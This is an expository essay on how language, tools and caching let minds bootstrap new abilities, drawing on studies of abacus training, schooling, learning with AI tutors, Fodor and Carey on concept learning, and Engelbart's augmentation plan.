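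Adults combine the clues easily. But when they had to repeat a stream of speech from headphones while they searched, they failed like the small children. Repeating speech is about as close as psychologists can come to briefly taking away an adult's use of words. Clapping back a rhythm was at least as demanding, but it did not affect them. Clark thinks that silently naming the combination ("left of the blue wall") keeps attention on it. Valeria Sovrano and colleagues (2002) found that fish can combine the shape of a tank with the colour of a wall, so words can't be the only way to do this.

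### Words for thinking about thoughts

Once somebody has put a thought into words, they can examine it as they would an object. In an example Clark adapts from Dennett, a chess player keeps losing because she brings her queen out too early. She never decided to do this. It is a side effect of other habits, so she has no rule to reject. After a friend points it out, the sentence "don't get your queen out early" comes to mind whenever she reaches for the piece. After enough games, she plays differently without having to recall the sentence.

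The sentence was useful because it turned a pattern in her behaviour into something she could notice and work on. Clark thinks much of how people improve themselves depends on this. To find the weak step in an argument, or work out what time of day they think best, people have to think about their own thinking, and he suspects nobody could do that without language. He offers the chess player as an illustration, but has no experiment comparable to those on numerals and tokens.

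Clark's larger claim about language draws on the biological idea of niche construction, in which animals change their surroundings in ways that change what they need to do to survive. A beaver's dam, for example, alters the river for the beaver and its offspring. Clark calls a structure a cognitive niche if it alters the problems that its users have to solve by thinking, as the bartender's glasses do. He cites a computer simulation by Edwin Hutchins and Brian Hazlehurst in which sailors passed down tide tables. Later generations learned faster and solved problems that earlier ones could not, although their inborn abilities were the same.

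Language is a niche in this sense, and Clark calls it a "super-niche" because people use it to build other niches. A teacher who designs a course needs words to describe what students find difficult, to argue with colleagues about the remedy and to write the exercises. The students then learn in surroundings that nobody could have planned without language, and some go on to design better courses. *Embodiment, Action, and Cognitive Extension*, a reader's notes on Clark's *Supersizing the Mind* (2008), quotes him as writing, "We self-engineer worlds in which to build better worlds to think in." By "worlds" he means things like classrooms, laboratories and notations.

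That is bootstrapping, with language as the resource that helps to make the others. The experiments support it only in part. They show that symbols can help with particular problems, sometimes unexpected ones. At the age of six, for example, Sheba walked between three hiding places, found oranges in two of them, and picked the numeral for the total. She did it correctly from the first trial, although nobody had taught her to add. When the researchers replaced the oranges with numerals, she could add those too. But people had supplied every numeral she used, and the experiments give no sign that the chimpanzees could extend the niche that people had built. Clark's claim is about thinkers who can extend their niche, and his evidence for that part is the ordinary history of schools and sciences.

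### What stays in the head

Sheba lost all the benefit of using numerals when the sweets came back, but the chimpanzees trained with tokens kept their ability after the tokens were removed. People also lose some abilities without the tool and keep others. The mental abacus is a particularly clear example of an ability they keep, since they can calculate by imagining an abacus when they no longer have a physical one.

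An abacus user adds by sliding beads along rods. With enough practice, some people can put the abacus away and calculate by moving imaginary beads, often twitching their fingers as they do. David Barner and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format*, followed 204 children in India, aged five to seven at the start, for three years. They randomly assigned some to abacus lessons and gave the rest extra lessons in ordinary mathematics. The abacus group ended up better at arithmetic, but not at working memory or other basic abilities. The children who gained most from the abacus were those whose memory for spatial patterns was already good when the study began.

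So the children really did take a tool inside, and it left them with one skill. Schooling might do more, because it trains so many skills for so long. The difficulty in measuring this is that children who score well on intelligence tests also tend to stay at school, so a plain comparison of graduates with early leavers would prove nothing. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined 42 data sets on more than 600,000 people from studies that had dealt with this problem in one of three ways:

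| How the studies separated schooling from prior ability | Average gain per extra year of school |
|--|--|
| Compared people who had the same test score before their schooling diverged | 1.2 IQ points |
| Used changes in the law that forced some children to stay longer | 2.1 IQ points |
| Compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 IQ points |

Most people score within 15 points of the average of 100, so even two points a year would make a large difference over a school career, if the gains accumulate. The last figure is probably so high because those studies tested children who were still at school, on abilities they were practising in lessons at the time. But studies that tested people in their seventies and later still found some gains.

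A higher intelligence test score need not mean higher general ability. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary (2015) had data on about a thousand Scots who took intelligence tests at 11 and again at about 70. Their results fitted best with education improving particular skills directly, without raising the general ability behind them. Education can still contribute to bootstrapping in that case, because somebody who reads, calculates and argues better can solve more problems, including problems in making new resources.

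Goldstone describes how training can change even fairly basic perception. The neuroscientist Susan Barry grew up unable to see depth by combining the images from her two eyes. As an adult, she practised with coloured beads at different distances, forcing both eyes to fix on the same bead, and eventually gained the ability. Afterwards, she could see depth this way without the beads. Goldstone also points to musicians, whose brain stems come to respond differently to both music and speech.

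He calls this hacking one's own mind, because the learner can't adjust anything in it directly. Barry could only choose what to practise and wait. According to Goldstone, the brain gradually moves a practised task from frontal circuits, which handle deliberate control, to circuits further back that run habits. This frees attention for finer distinctions, which the learner can then practise. The change is slow and happens only if the learner does the task, as the child does by pushing the beads and Barry did by moving her eyes. A tool that does the task for the learner doesn't produce this change, however well it works.

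### Learning with AI and then working without it

Programs such as ChatGPT can now do many school and office tasks from start to finish. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) discuss what happens to people's skills when they hand over work like this, and add that it may also affect how much knowledge they acquire, meaning what they can retrieve from memory after studying or experiencing it. Several experiments have measured the effect by taking the AI away.

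In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school. In each of four mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three ways of practising. Some used only their books and notes. Others used GPT Base, which was much like ordinary ChatGPT running GPT-4. The rest used GPT Tutor, the same model with instructions to give hints rather than answers and with teachers' notes on the right solutions and common mistakes.

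During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than pupils with only books, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than the group with only books, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as that group. Pupils with GPT Base had often just asked for the answer, but they thought they had learned as much as everybody else.

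The harm came from letting pupils skip the practice, not from AI as such, since both programs ran on the same model. Pupils did far better in practice with GPT Tutor, but without it they did no better than pupils who had practised with books, so most of the gain lasted only while they had the tool.

Adults learning on the job show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, most early in their careers, to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without it, and the AI group averaged 50 per cent against 67 per cent for the others. The AI group had finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The gap in quiz scores was largest on debugging questions, probably because the group without AI had run into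 more errors and had to fix them.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how programmers used the assistant. Those who had it write all the code generally scored below 40 per cent. Those who asked it to explain things, or who wrote their own code and asked it only about concepts, scored 65 per cent or more, close to the group without AI. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions might have done well anyway. The study also had only 52 people in all, with a handful using each approach.

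These studies are of learners. The best-known evidence on whether experts lose skills they already have comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors still did some examinations without the system, and in these the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before it was introduced to 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

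All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. A fall of six percentage points means missed growths. But nobody had randomly assigned the doctors to use the system, and the patients or the workload may have changed over the same months. It would also be surprising for an expert to lose so much skill so quickly. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the highlight, a lapse of attention that would be easier to reverse. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

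AI does not always improve people's performance while they are using it. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* cites a study of 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks, in which help from AI made some of them more accurate and others less. A doctor who can't tell when the program is wrong may do better without it.

In some experiments, people have also learned more with AI than without it. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-class Active Learning*, Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave 194 Harvard physics students two lessons, one in class with group exercises and an instructor, and the other at home with an AI tutor. Tests straight after each lesson showed that students learned about twice as much from the tutor, in less time. The researchers had designed the tutor to take students through one step at a time and to avoid giving away solutions.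 The tests came too soon to show how much the students would remember a month later.

The studies suggest that the harm depends largely on whether the learner or the AI does the part of the work that teaches the skill. The harm mostly disappears when the AI gives hints or explanations and the learner still has to produce the answer. Learners may not use AI this way on their own, because asking for the answer is quicker, and the pupils in Turkey could not tell whether the help was harming their learning. The experiments lasted only hours or weeks and used models that are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which removes one cause of harm, but they also leave people less to do.

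### How much dependence matters

Someone could accept all these results without being worried by them. Hardly anybody minds that astronomers can no longer use logarithm tables. Clark (2025), in *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, responds similarly to fears about dependence. He argues that humans naturally build thinking systems out of brains and other things, and that recognising this should change how we see both the threats and the promises of AI.

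The reply relies on the theory of the extended mind, which Clark and the philosopher David Chalmers put forward in 1998. They held that if something outside the head does a job we would call thinking if it went on inside, it is part of the person's thinking. On this view, an exam without the AI is a bit like an exam without one's glasses, because it measures a system with one part removed. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* uses the theory to reject the charge in its title, though it also says there is still reason to worry.

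Not all philosophers accept the theory. Goldstone quotes Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, who doubt that science will find interesting regularities that cover people together with their various gadgets. Whether or not the theory is right, people will need the ability they have given up if the tool may be missing, as it was for some of the Polish patients. They also need some of it to check the tool's results. Someone who can't estimate that 48 times 21 is about 1,000 won't notice when they have mistyped it on a calculator.

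Improving a tool usually requires understanding what it does, and this is the need for understanding that matters most for bootstrapping. The engineers who replaced the slide rule knew about logarithms. If programmers stop learning to debug, they can still produce a lot of software with the tools they have, but it is less clear who would make better tools, unless the tools can do that too.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong Go program to grade 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play barely changed for decades, then rose soon after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also began to make more moves that nobody had tried before. Tournament rules bar players from consulting a program during a game, so they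 had become better at playing without one. Some of the improvement may have come from memorising openings that the programs often played. But because the players had to play unaided, they had good reason to study the programs' moves until they could find strong ones themselves.

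## Whether a mind can reach ideas richer than those it began with

The Go players who studied AlphaGo learned to find moves that nobody had tried, but anyone who knew the rules could already have described those moves. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that all learning is like this, in that people can find out which of their possible thoughts are true or useful but can't learn to think something that was impossible for them before. If he was right, human biology limits how far bootstrapping can go.

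### Fodor's argument

Fodor published the argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and returned to it in 1980 and several times afterwards. He held that people think in a kind of inner language, with basic concepts and rules for combining them. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, examine several versions of his reasoning, which runs roughly like this:

1. To learn a concept, a person forms hypotheses about what it is and tests them against examples.
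2. A person can test a hypothesis only if they can already express it in their inner language.
3. The correct hypothesis has the same content as the concept.
4. So anyone who learns a concept could already express it.
5. So nobody can learn a system of thought more powerful than the one they already have.

Suppose a psychologist shows a woman a series of objects and tells her which ones are "daxes". She guesses that daxes are red, then that they are small, and finally that they are small or red, which fits every example. She has learned what the word means, but to make that guess she must already have been able to think about things that are small or red. If "dax" stood for an idea she couldn't put together from concepts she had, she would never guess it. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to the programming language Python, where nothing anyone writes in the language expands what it can express.

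Fodor argued in 1981 that nobody has managed to define most everyday concepts in terms of simpler ones, so people can't learn them by combining simpler ones. He accepted the startling consequence that people must have these concepts innately, even the concept of a carburettor, though he added, "I am not convinced myself." He allowed that experience might trigger a concept that a person had never used, much as a blow to the head might in principle. He didn't count this as learning, because the experience gives the person no evidence for the concept.

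Hilary Putnam objected that evolution can't have prepared people for every idea that future cultures would need. The objection makes Fodor's conclusion hard to believe, but it doesn't show which step of his argument is wrong.

If the argument holds, resources can make thoughts easier to have but can't make new ones possible. On Fodor's view, either an accountant with a bag of clay tokens could already have expressed one of Viète's algebraic formulas in thought, or no teacher could ever have explained it to him. Spinoza's "native strength" would then determine the intellect's limit as well as its starting point. But the argument doesn't establish where that limit is, so it could be very high.

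### How children learn what number words mean

Susan Carey, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks that children learn ideas richer than those they began with. In *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts* (2004), she calls this ability uniquely human and considers it more important than other differences between people and apes. Her main example is counting.

Young children learn to recite "one, two, three" and so on, up to six or higher, while the words are still placeholders, with a fixed order but no numerical meaning. A child then becomes a "one-knower", who hands over one toy when asked for one, and a handful when asked for any other number. Some months later she becomes a "two-knower", then a "three-knower" and sometimes a "four-knower". These stages take about a year. Then, at about three and a half, she seems to work out, all at once, what the other number words she can recite mean.

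Carey's explanation starts from children's ability, before they can count, to keep track of up to three or four things. A two-knower can hold a pair of objects in mind and check whether a set matches it one for one. Seven objects are too many to hold in mind this way. But the child eventually notices that when she moves from "one" to "two" in the counting list, the set grows by one object, and that the same happens from "two" to "three". She infers that every word in the list means one more than the word before it.

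The child did not get the idea of exactly seven from what she started with, because her mental pictures of sets were too small and her list of words had nothing to do with quantity. *Precis of the origin of concepts* (Carey, 2011) therefore describes the new number system as more powerful than the systems it came from, and calls the process Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

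The philosopher Georges Rey replied that children could express these numbers all along and had only made them available for use. Carey (2014) answered that in this sense everybody is born with every concept they will ever have. A child clearly has the potential to acquire the idea of seven, but that potential doesn't explain how she acquires it.

### The objection about the next number

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006) argue in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap* that the child's final inference can't give her the idea of number, because it works only if she already knows how numbers continue. They imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who can recite the number words up to "nine" and know what "one", "two" and "three" mean. Both twins infer that each number word means one more than the word before it.

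Fran then learns "ten", "eleven" and so on, but Jan's "diabolic parent" teaches her that "none" comes after "nine" and that the list then starts again. Jan says "none" for ten biscuits on a plate and "one" for 21. She still follows the rule, because she moves on by one word for each biscuit added. But she has only ten numbers, which repeat like the hours on a clock, whereas the ordinary counting numbers never return to the start.

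Rips and colleagues think it is beside the point that a parent wouldn't normally do this. Ordinary children end up with the right numbers because they also learn how to continue the list, and Carey's account takes this for granted. Until the twins have learned more number words, "the next word after nine" has no meaning for either of them.

To rule out Jan's system and others like it, a child would need to know three more things:

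- The first number doesn't come after any other number.
- Two different numbers never have the same next number.
- Every number can be reached from the first by going to the next one again and again.

In 1888, the mathematician Richard Dedekind defined the natural numbers by conditions like these. A child who knew them would already have the idea of number, and wouldn't need to infer it from "one", "two" and "three".

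The objection is stronger against some versions of Carey's claim than others. It shows that the inference doesn't teach children that numbers go on for ever. But a child who can recite up to nine can still use the inference to learn what "seven" means. Carey (2008) replied along similar lines in *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations*, saying that her critics had a mistaken idea of what counts as a precursor to the concept of number.

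### A computer model of the child's leap

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, built a computer model to test whether a learner could make the leap without already knowing the answer. The model searches for a procedure that takes a set of objects and gives a number word. It builds procedures from simple operations, such as checking whether a set has exactly one, two or three members, taking one member away, and moving to the next word in a memorised list. A procedure can also use itself as a step, which programmers call recursion.

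A two-knower's procedure answers "one" for one object and "two" for two, and otherwise has no answer. The procedure that works for every word on the list is hardly any longer:

- If the set has one member, answer "one".
- Otherwise, take one member away, find the word for what is left, and answer with the next word in the list.

For three ducks, the model takes away one duck and then another. The remaining duck is "one", so two ducks are "two" and three are "three".

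The researchers gave the model examples of number words paired with sets, in which small numbers were the most common, as they are when adults talk to young children. The model then compared procedures by Bayes' rule:

P(procedure | examples) ∝ P(examples | procedure) × P(procedure)

The last term is the probability the model assigns to a procedure before it has any evidence. This probability is higher for shorter procedures, with an extra penalty for recursion because recursion takes more memory. The other term on the right measures how well a procedure predicts the words in the examples, and it penalises a wrong answer more than no answer.

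With few examples, the model ranked the one-knower's procedure highest. As examples accumulated, it went through the two-knower and three-knower stages and then jumped to the recursive procedure, which ranked highest by 200 examples. These stages came from the balance between keeping a procedure simple and explaining more of the examples, and nobody had programmed them into the model.

The model could also have expressed a system like Jan's, which starts again after five. It gave that system a low probability because the procedure is longer and gives the wrong words for larger sets. When the researchers labelled the sets using this system, the model learned it instead, although they had to adjust its search. So the model's preference for ordinary numbers wasn't built in.

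The model doesn't fully answer Rips and colleagues, because Piantadosi and colleagues gave it the list of words ready-made. A child also has to learn that the list never returns to an earlier word. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that after fifty new words, it would be surprising if the next one repeated an earlier word, but they did not model this. They also cite an interview with a child called D.S., who had not drawn that conclusion and believed that numbers go up to "million and ninety-nine" and then back to zero. When the interviewer mentioned a million one hundred, D.S. answered, "Well, I wish there was a million and one hundred".

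The timing of the leap is weaker evidence than the order of the stages, because it depends on how strong the researchers make the bias against recursion. With no extra bias, the model makes the leap too early, soon after it learns "one". The stages stay roughly right even when the bias varies enormously, but the model can't predict exactly when a child will make the leap.

The model also leaps for a different reason. Carey's child notices a similarity between the list and the sets, whereas the model changes procedure when the old one leaves too many examples unexplained. A learner that only ever heard "one", "two" and "three" would never leap. In *Can statistical learning bootstrap the integers?* (2013), Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield question whether the model bootstraps in Carey's sense. Barner, who led the study of abacus lessons in India, rejects Carey's assumption that children build numbers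 out of their perception of small sets. He argues that they learn small and large numbers in separate ways, and that neither begins with perception.

The model does show how much a learner can depend on a resource. Number words help people remember quantities, but the model also relies on their order. If children memorised the number words in alphabetical order, the next word would no longer mean one more, and Piantadosi and colleagues predict that the children would never make the leap.

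None of this contradicts Fodor's conclusion, because the model could express the recursive procedure from the start and learned by finding it among countless others. But a procedure is of little use if the learner can express it but has almost no chance of finding it, so the practical question is how the search can succeed.

### Keeping a good idea for later use

Caching can make a search easier by storing a solution or concept as a single unit and reusing it in more complex ones. Computer scientists call a related method library learning, and some AI systems now store skills this way.

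Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2024), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, tested whether people do the same. Across four experiments, they showed 570 adults animations in which a "magic egg" bumped into a stick made up of segments and changed its length. The eggs had stripes and spots. In the main experiment, the rule was:

new length = stripes × old length − spots

An egg with two stripes and one spot turned a stick of three segments into one of five. Participants saw three examples, guessed the rule and predicted what would happen in eight new cases. Then they saw three more examples, and guessed and predicted again.

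One group first saw eggs with only stripes, from which they could work out that stripes multiply. Another group saw the same six examples but started with the three that also had spots. By the end, both groups had all six examples on the screen. The results below also include a repeat of the experiment with the roles of stripes and spots swapped.

| Result after all six examples | Simple examples first | Simple examples last |
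|--|--|--|
| Predictions that matched the true rule | 44.7% | 22.6% |
| People who described the true rule | 37.8% | 6% |

Random guessing would have matched the rule about 6 per cent of the time. In the group that began with simple examples, 79 per cent of those who first discovered the multiplication went on to find the whole rule.

Most of the other group began with complicated guesses. One person wrote that the stick shrinks if there are more stripes than dots and grows if there are fewer. About half of those who began this way kept their guess or made it even more complicated after seeing the simple examples. So caching can also mislead people if they store a bad idea and build on it. *Constructing Deep Concepts through Shallow Search*, by the same researchers, therefore warns that bootstrapping is not a "free lunch".

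People seem to have preferred to add or subtract after multiplying, whichever operation they learned first. Some groups saw examples that also fitted a different rule, in which the egg takes away segments before it multiplies. When these groups learned about multiplication first, about a quarter described the original rule and hardly anybody described the alternative. When they learned about subtraction first, fewer people described the original rule, but only five described the alternative.

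Zhao and colleagues compared these answers with several computer models. The best-fitting model stored partial rules and searched only for very simple combinations of what it had. Once it had stored "stripes × old length" as one unit, it only had to subtract the spots. A similar model that did not store partial rules tended to find the full rule whichever examples came first, unlike the participants.

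The experiment shows that the same person, with the same evidence and starting concepts, may or may not reach an idea depending on what they have stored along the way. It doesn't show people learning a basic concept from nothing, because the participants already understood multiplication and subtraction.

### How much caching can save

A keypad lock makes the saving easy to calculate. Suppose the lock has ten digits and its code is 482748274827. Someone who knows only that the code has twelve digits may have to try

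10 × 10 × … × 10 = 10^12 sequences.

At one a second, this would take more than 30,000 years. Now suppose the lock clicks whenever somebody enters 4827. There are only 10^4, or 10,000, sequences of four digits, so the searcher will hear the click within three hours. She can then treat 4827 as an eleventh key. The full code is this new key pressed three times, and there are 11^3, or 1,331, ways to press three keys out of eleven. In all, she needs at most

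10^4 + 11^3 = 11,331 tries,

which is about 90 million times fewer.

Caching the piece made the difference, but without the click she would have had no reason to keep 4827 rather than any of the other 9,999 pieces. If she kept them all, she would have 10,010 keys and about 10^12 ways to press three of them. Her search would then be about as long as it was at the start, unless she happened to guess that the code repeats itself.

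So the piece must be recognisable as useful on its own, before the whole is complete. Ashby's method of testing each component separately has the same requirement. In the experiment with the eggs, the simple examples served as the click, because "stripes × old length" explained all three perfectly. People who started with the harder examples had no sign that multiplication was worth keeping.

Many real problems give no such signal. Half of a proof may look no more promising than a dead end, and a part of a machine may do nothing until all the others are in place. Caching saves much less in these cases, and it also adds work, because every stored unit is one more to consider at each later step.

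### What a mind can express and what it can find

Rule and Piantadosi use caching to separate two questions that Fodor treats as one. One is what a mind could express with unlimited time and memory. They argue that people can already express anything that any computer could. Alan Turing modelled his universal machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and people can learn to follow and reason about such machines. If thinking is a kind of computation, Fodor would be right that learning can't add to what people could express, but that would be because they could already express everything any mind could.

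That conclusion depends on thinking being computation, which not everyone accepts. It also depends on unlimited memory, which no person has. The person Turing described used paper, which is itself a resource, to write on.

The other question is what a mind can do with the time and memory it actually has. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once, so it can't form a thought that takes six. If it stores two groups of three symbols and names each group, it can form the thought by combining the two names. Learning has then made a new thought possible. Fodor knew about limits like this but considered them theoretically uninteresting. Since all toolmakers have limited memory, these limits matter a great deal for bootstrapping.

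Rule and Piantadosi also suggest that having a concept is a matter of degree, and illustrate this with word processors. The text of *The Hobbit* contains about 587,000 bits of information, and someone with an ordinary keyboard has to supply essentially all of it. Another program also has nineteen unlabelled buttons, each of which adds one chapter. There are 19! orders in which to press each button once, so the user has to supply only log₂(19!), or about 57 bits. Both programs can produce exactly the same texts, but one of them already contains nearly all of this one. They define how far a mind possesses a concept *c* as

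T(*c*) − R(*c*),

where T is all the information in the concept and R is the part that the mind still has to get from elsewhere. For *The Hobbit*, this is close to zero with the keyboard and about 586,943 bits with the chapter buttons. Nobody knows how to measure T for a concept such as a carburettor, so the formula is more a way of thinking about learning than a tool for measuring it.

Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, uses a similar idea to escape what he calls "Fodor's Circle". A learner that comes up with hypotheses at random might hit on the right one today and not again for years. Deigan argues that the learner doesn't really have the concept until it has given the hypothesis a label it can use to return to it reliably. The learner can therefore test a hypothesis before it has the concept, which Fodor thought impossible.

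On this view, the accountant with the clay tokens may in principle have been able to think of the theorem behind Babbage's engine. But he would have had to find it among an immense number of other possible thoughts, while Babbage could start from ideas that other people had already found, tested and named.

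## When gains produce further gains

Babbage had a better starting point than the accountant because the people who came between them had used each notation to develop the next. They mostly did this without a plan. Someone would invent a notation to solve a particular problem, and others would later find that it helped them invent new ones. The American engineer Douglas Engelbart, best known for the computer mouse, thought that people could do this on purpose, and much faster.

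### Engelbart's plan

Engelbart (1986), in *Workstation History and the Augmented Knowledge Workshop*, traces his work on computer workstations to a lifelong commitment he made in early 1951. Eleven years later, at the Stanford Research Institute in California, he set out his plan in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the US Air Force. He wanted to make people better at understanding complex situations and at solving the problems they found there. The system he proposed to improve was a trained person together with three kinds of resource:

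- Language: the concepts into which someone divides up the world, and the symbols they attach to those concepts.
- Artefacts: physical objects, including those for handling symbols, such as pencils and computers.
- Methodology: the procedures and strategies with which someone organises their work on a problem.

Engelbart listed training separately from tools, language and methods because these do little for a person who lacks the skill to use them. Someone who grew up far from any road may have the same inborn abilities as a city driver, but can't drive through traffic until they have learned how in small steps.

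During the study, people joked that Engelbart was looking for an "intelligence amplifier", a term he credited to Ashby. He rejected the term at first because he did not intend to raise anyone's native intelligence. He later accepted it on the understanding that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system. He was trying to raise what people could do with assistance, whether or not their unaided ability changed.

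He expected one improvement to lead to others, and used an imaginary writing machine to explain how. The machine is an electric typewriter with a pen-like reader. When the writer sweeps the reader over a line of an old draft, the machine types the line again. At first this only saves retyping. But a writer who can rearrange text so easily can begin with a jumble of thoughts and sort them out afterwards. She can also keep special files that she uses and adds to in every piece of work, which would have been too much trouble before. With those files, she can work in more complicated ways.

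The writer could always have kept such files, but they were worth the effort only once copying became easy. Engelbart therefore wanted to redesign language, artefacts and methods together. He thought that if people left this to the market, manufacturers would sell slightly better typewriters, users would slowly adjust their habits, and nobody would want a more radical machine until then.

Engelbart had in mind a computer with a screen, at a time when few people had used either. He describes an architect designing a house on a steep hillside. The computer, which he calls the "clerk", redraws the building from any angle and calculates that one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6.30 on midsummer mornings. The architect's lists of requirements grow into a structure of linked notes. He can store the notes and the design on tape for a builder or another architect to explore and add to.

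### A pencil tied to a brick

Engelbart's plan depended on the idea that tools for handling symbols affect how people think. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had argued that the structure of a language limits its speakers' view of the world. Engelbart proposed that both a culture's language and its capacity for intellectual work depend directly on people's means of handling symbols outside their heads.

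He couldn't easily test this by giving people a much better tool than a pencil, since nobody had one, so he tried a worse one. He tied a pencil to a brick and used it to write the sentence "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization".

| How he produced the sentence | Time |
|--|--|
| Typewriter | 7 seconds |
| Ordinary pencil | 20 seconds |
| Pencil tied to a brick | 65 seconds |
| Pencil tied to a brick, in larger writing | 42 seconds |

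Engelbart then imagined a civilisation in which the brick was the best writing tool. He thought its governments and businesses would keep records quite differently, its symbols would take fewer strokes to write, and fewer people would bother to work through long calculations or try out complicated new concepts. *Writing Bricks* (Roach, 2024) quotes a later talk in which he said it was only "happenstance" that our bodies and tools are the right size for writing quickly.

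The times in the table show that the brick slowed Engelbart's writing, but not that it changed his thinking, and he claimed only a little intuitive support for the larger idea. People who had only bricks to write with might also have found some other way to work, such as training their memories. But if every line of algebra took three times as long to write, mathematicians would skip many of the rough attempts that now lead them to better methods.

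### Tools for the people who make tools

Engelbart's strategy was to "pursue the quickest gains first" and to use the extra ability to pursue the next ones. He recommended setting four to six people to work on tools for their own programming. They would start with simple ways to write and rearrange text and diagrams, and build up from there. He compared these tools to rough scaffolding that would give them a better view of the problem before they built anything carefully.

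He gave nine reasons for starting with programmers, several of them practical. A programmer can solve large, realistic problems alone, which makes experiments simpler. Computer programs have an unambiguous form, so a computer can easily help with them. A programmer's improvement is also fairly easy to measure, because a program either works or doesn't.

The ninth reason was the most important for bootstrapping. The researchers had to write programs to build the system, so anything that helped programmers would also speed up the research. Engelbart called this the "basic regenerative feature" of his plan. For example, if the researchers wrote a program that finds mistakes in other programs, they could use it to check its own next version. Building a system for architects first might have led to better houses, but the researchers would still have had their old tools.

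Descartes had similarly advised the smith to make hammers before swords. Engelbart also planned for people outside the research group to use its results. Once the first group had succeeded, one team would go on making tools for the researchers, and another would adapt the results for outside users. Those users would get one kit for solving problems and another for extending the first, so that they could also make their own tools.

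Engelbart had once favoured controlled experiments from the start, but he came to think that real improvements would be obvious to the people using them. He thought the group should add more scientific methods only if it saw no clear gains after about a year. This was a sensible way to start quickly, but people who judge their own progress can easily mistake a more enjoyable way of working for a more productive one.

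Nearly thirty years later, Engelbart and Engelbart (1991), in *Bootstrapping Organizations Into the 21st Century*, extended the plan to whole organisations. They divided an organisation's work into three activities, which are easy to picture in a hospital:

- A: the core business, such as treating patients.
- B: improving the core business, such as introducing a better system for patients' records.
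- C: improving how the organisation improves, such as finding a quicker way to try out new systems on one ward and learn from the results.

Douglas Engelbart and his daughter Christina recommended that C concentrate on skills that all three activities need, such as spotting problems, planning solutions and recording lessons. A hospital that gets better at recording lessons will treat patients better, choose better systems and run better trials. They called this extra benefit "bootstrapping leverage". They also recommended that the people doing C be the first to try their own methods, as the programmers were in 1962. The Doug Engelbart Institute describes the result as compound returns on an organisation's "collective IQ", because an organisation that raises it also gets better at raising it further.

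This gives the hospital a reason to spend money on C apart from any benefit to this year's patients. A hospital that assigns a tenth of its staff to C treats fewer patients now, and it gains overall only if the improvements last long enough to make up for that loss.

### What the laboratory built

According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, the laboratory received funding from 1963 and followed the bootstrapping strategy for about fifteen years. The Computer History Museum says Engelbart and his teams really built only one big thing, the oNLine System, or NLS. The engineer Bill English developed the mouse, an accessory to NLS, from Engelbart's idea. By 1968 NLS users could edit text on a screen, follow links between documents and work on shared files. Engelbart demonstrated the system that year to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco, in what people now call the "mother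 of all demos".

According to TidBITS's *Douglas Engelbart* (1998), everyday computing had come to look much like Engelbart's demonstrations of the 1960s but had missed the main point of his goals. People had adopted the mouse and hyperlinks, but not his plan to keep improving how they improve things.

*Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision* (2013) quotes the computer scientist Alan Kay's explanation that Engelbart "was trying to make a violin", and most people don't want to learn the violin. Engelbart cared little about making his system easy to use because he expected people to train for it. This may well explain why the public preferred simpler computers. It doesn't explain why Engelbart's own laboratory failed to advance rapidly, because its staff had learned the system and were using it every day to improve it. To explain that, we need to know how much each improvement helped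 with the next.

### How far a first gain can go

Suppose a new tool raises a team's ability by 10 points, and the team then uses its extra ability to improve its tools again. The feedback factor, *k*, is the size of the further gain that each point of gain produces in the next round. If the first gain is *g*, the total is

*T* = *g* + *gk* + *gk*² + *gk*³ + …

Everything after the first term is *k* times the whole series. So *T* = *g* + *kT*, which gives

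*T* = *g* / (1 − *k*).

This works only when *k* is below 1. At 1 or above, the gains never shrink and the total has no limit.

| Feedback factor *k* | Gains in the first four rounds | Total in the end |
|--|--|--|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29 | 100 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 10, 11, 12.1, 13.31 | No limit |

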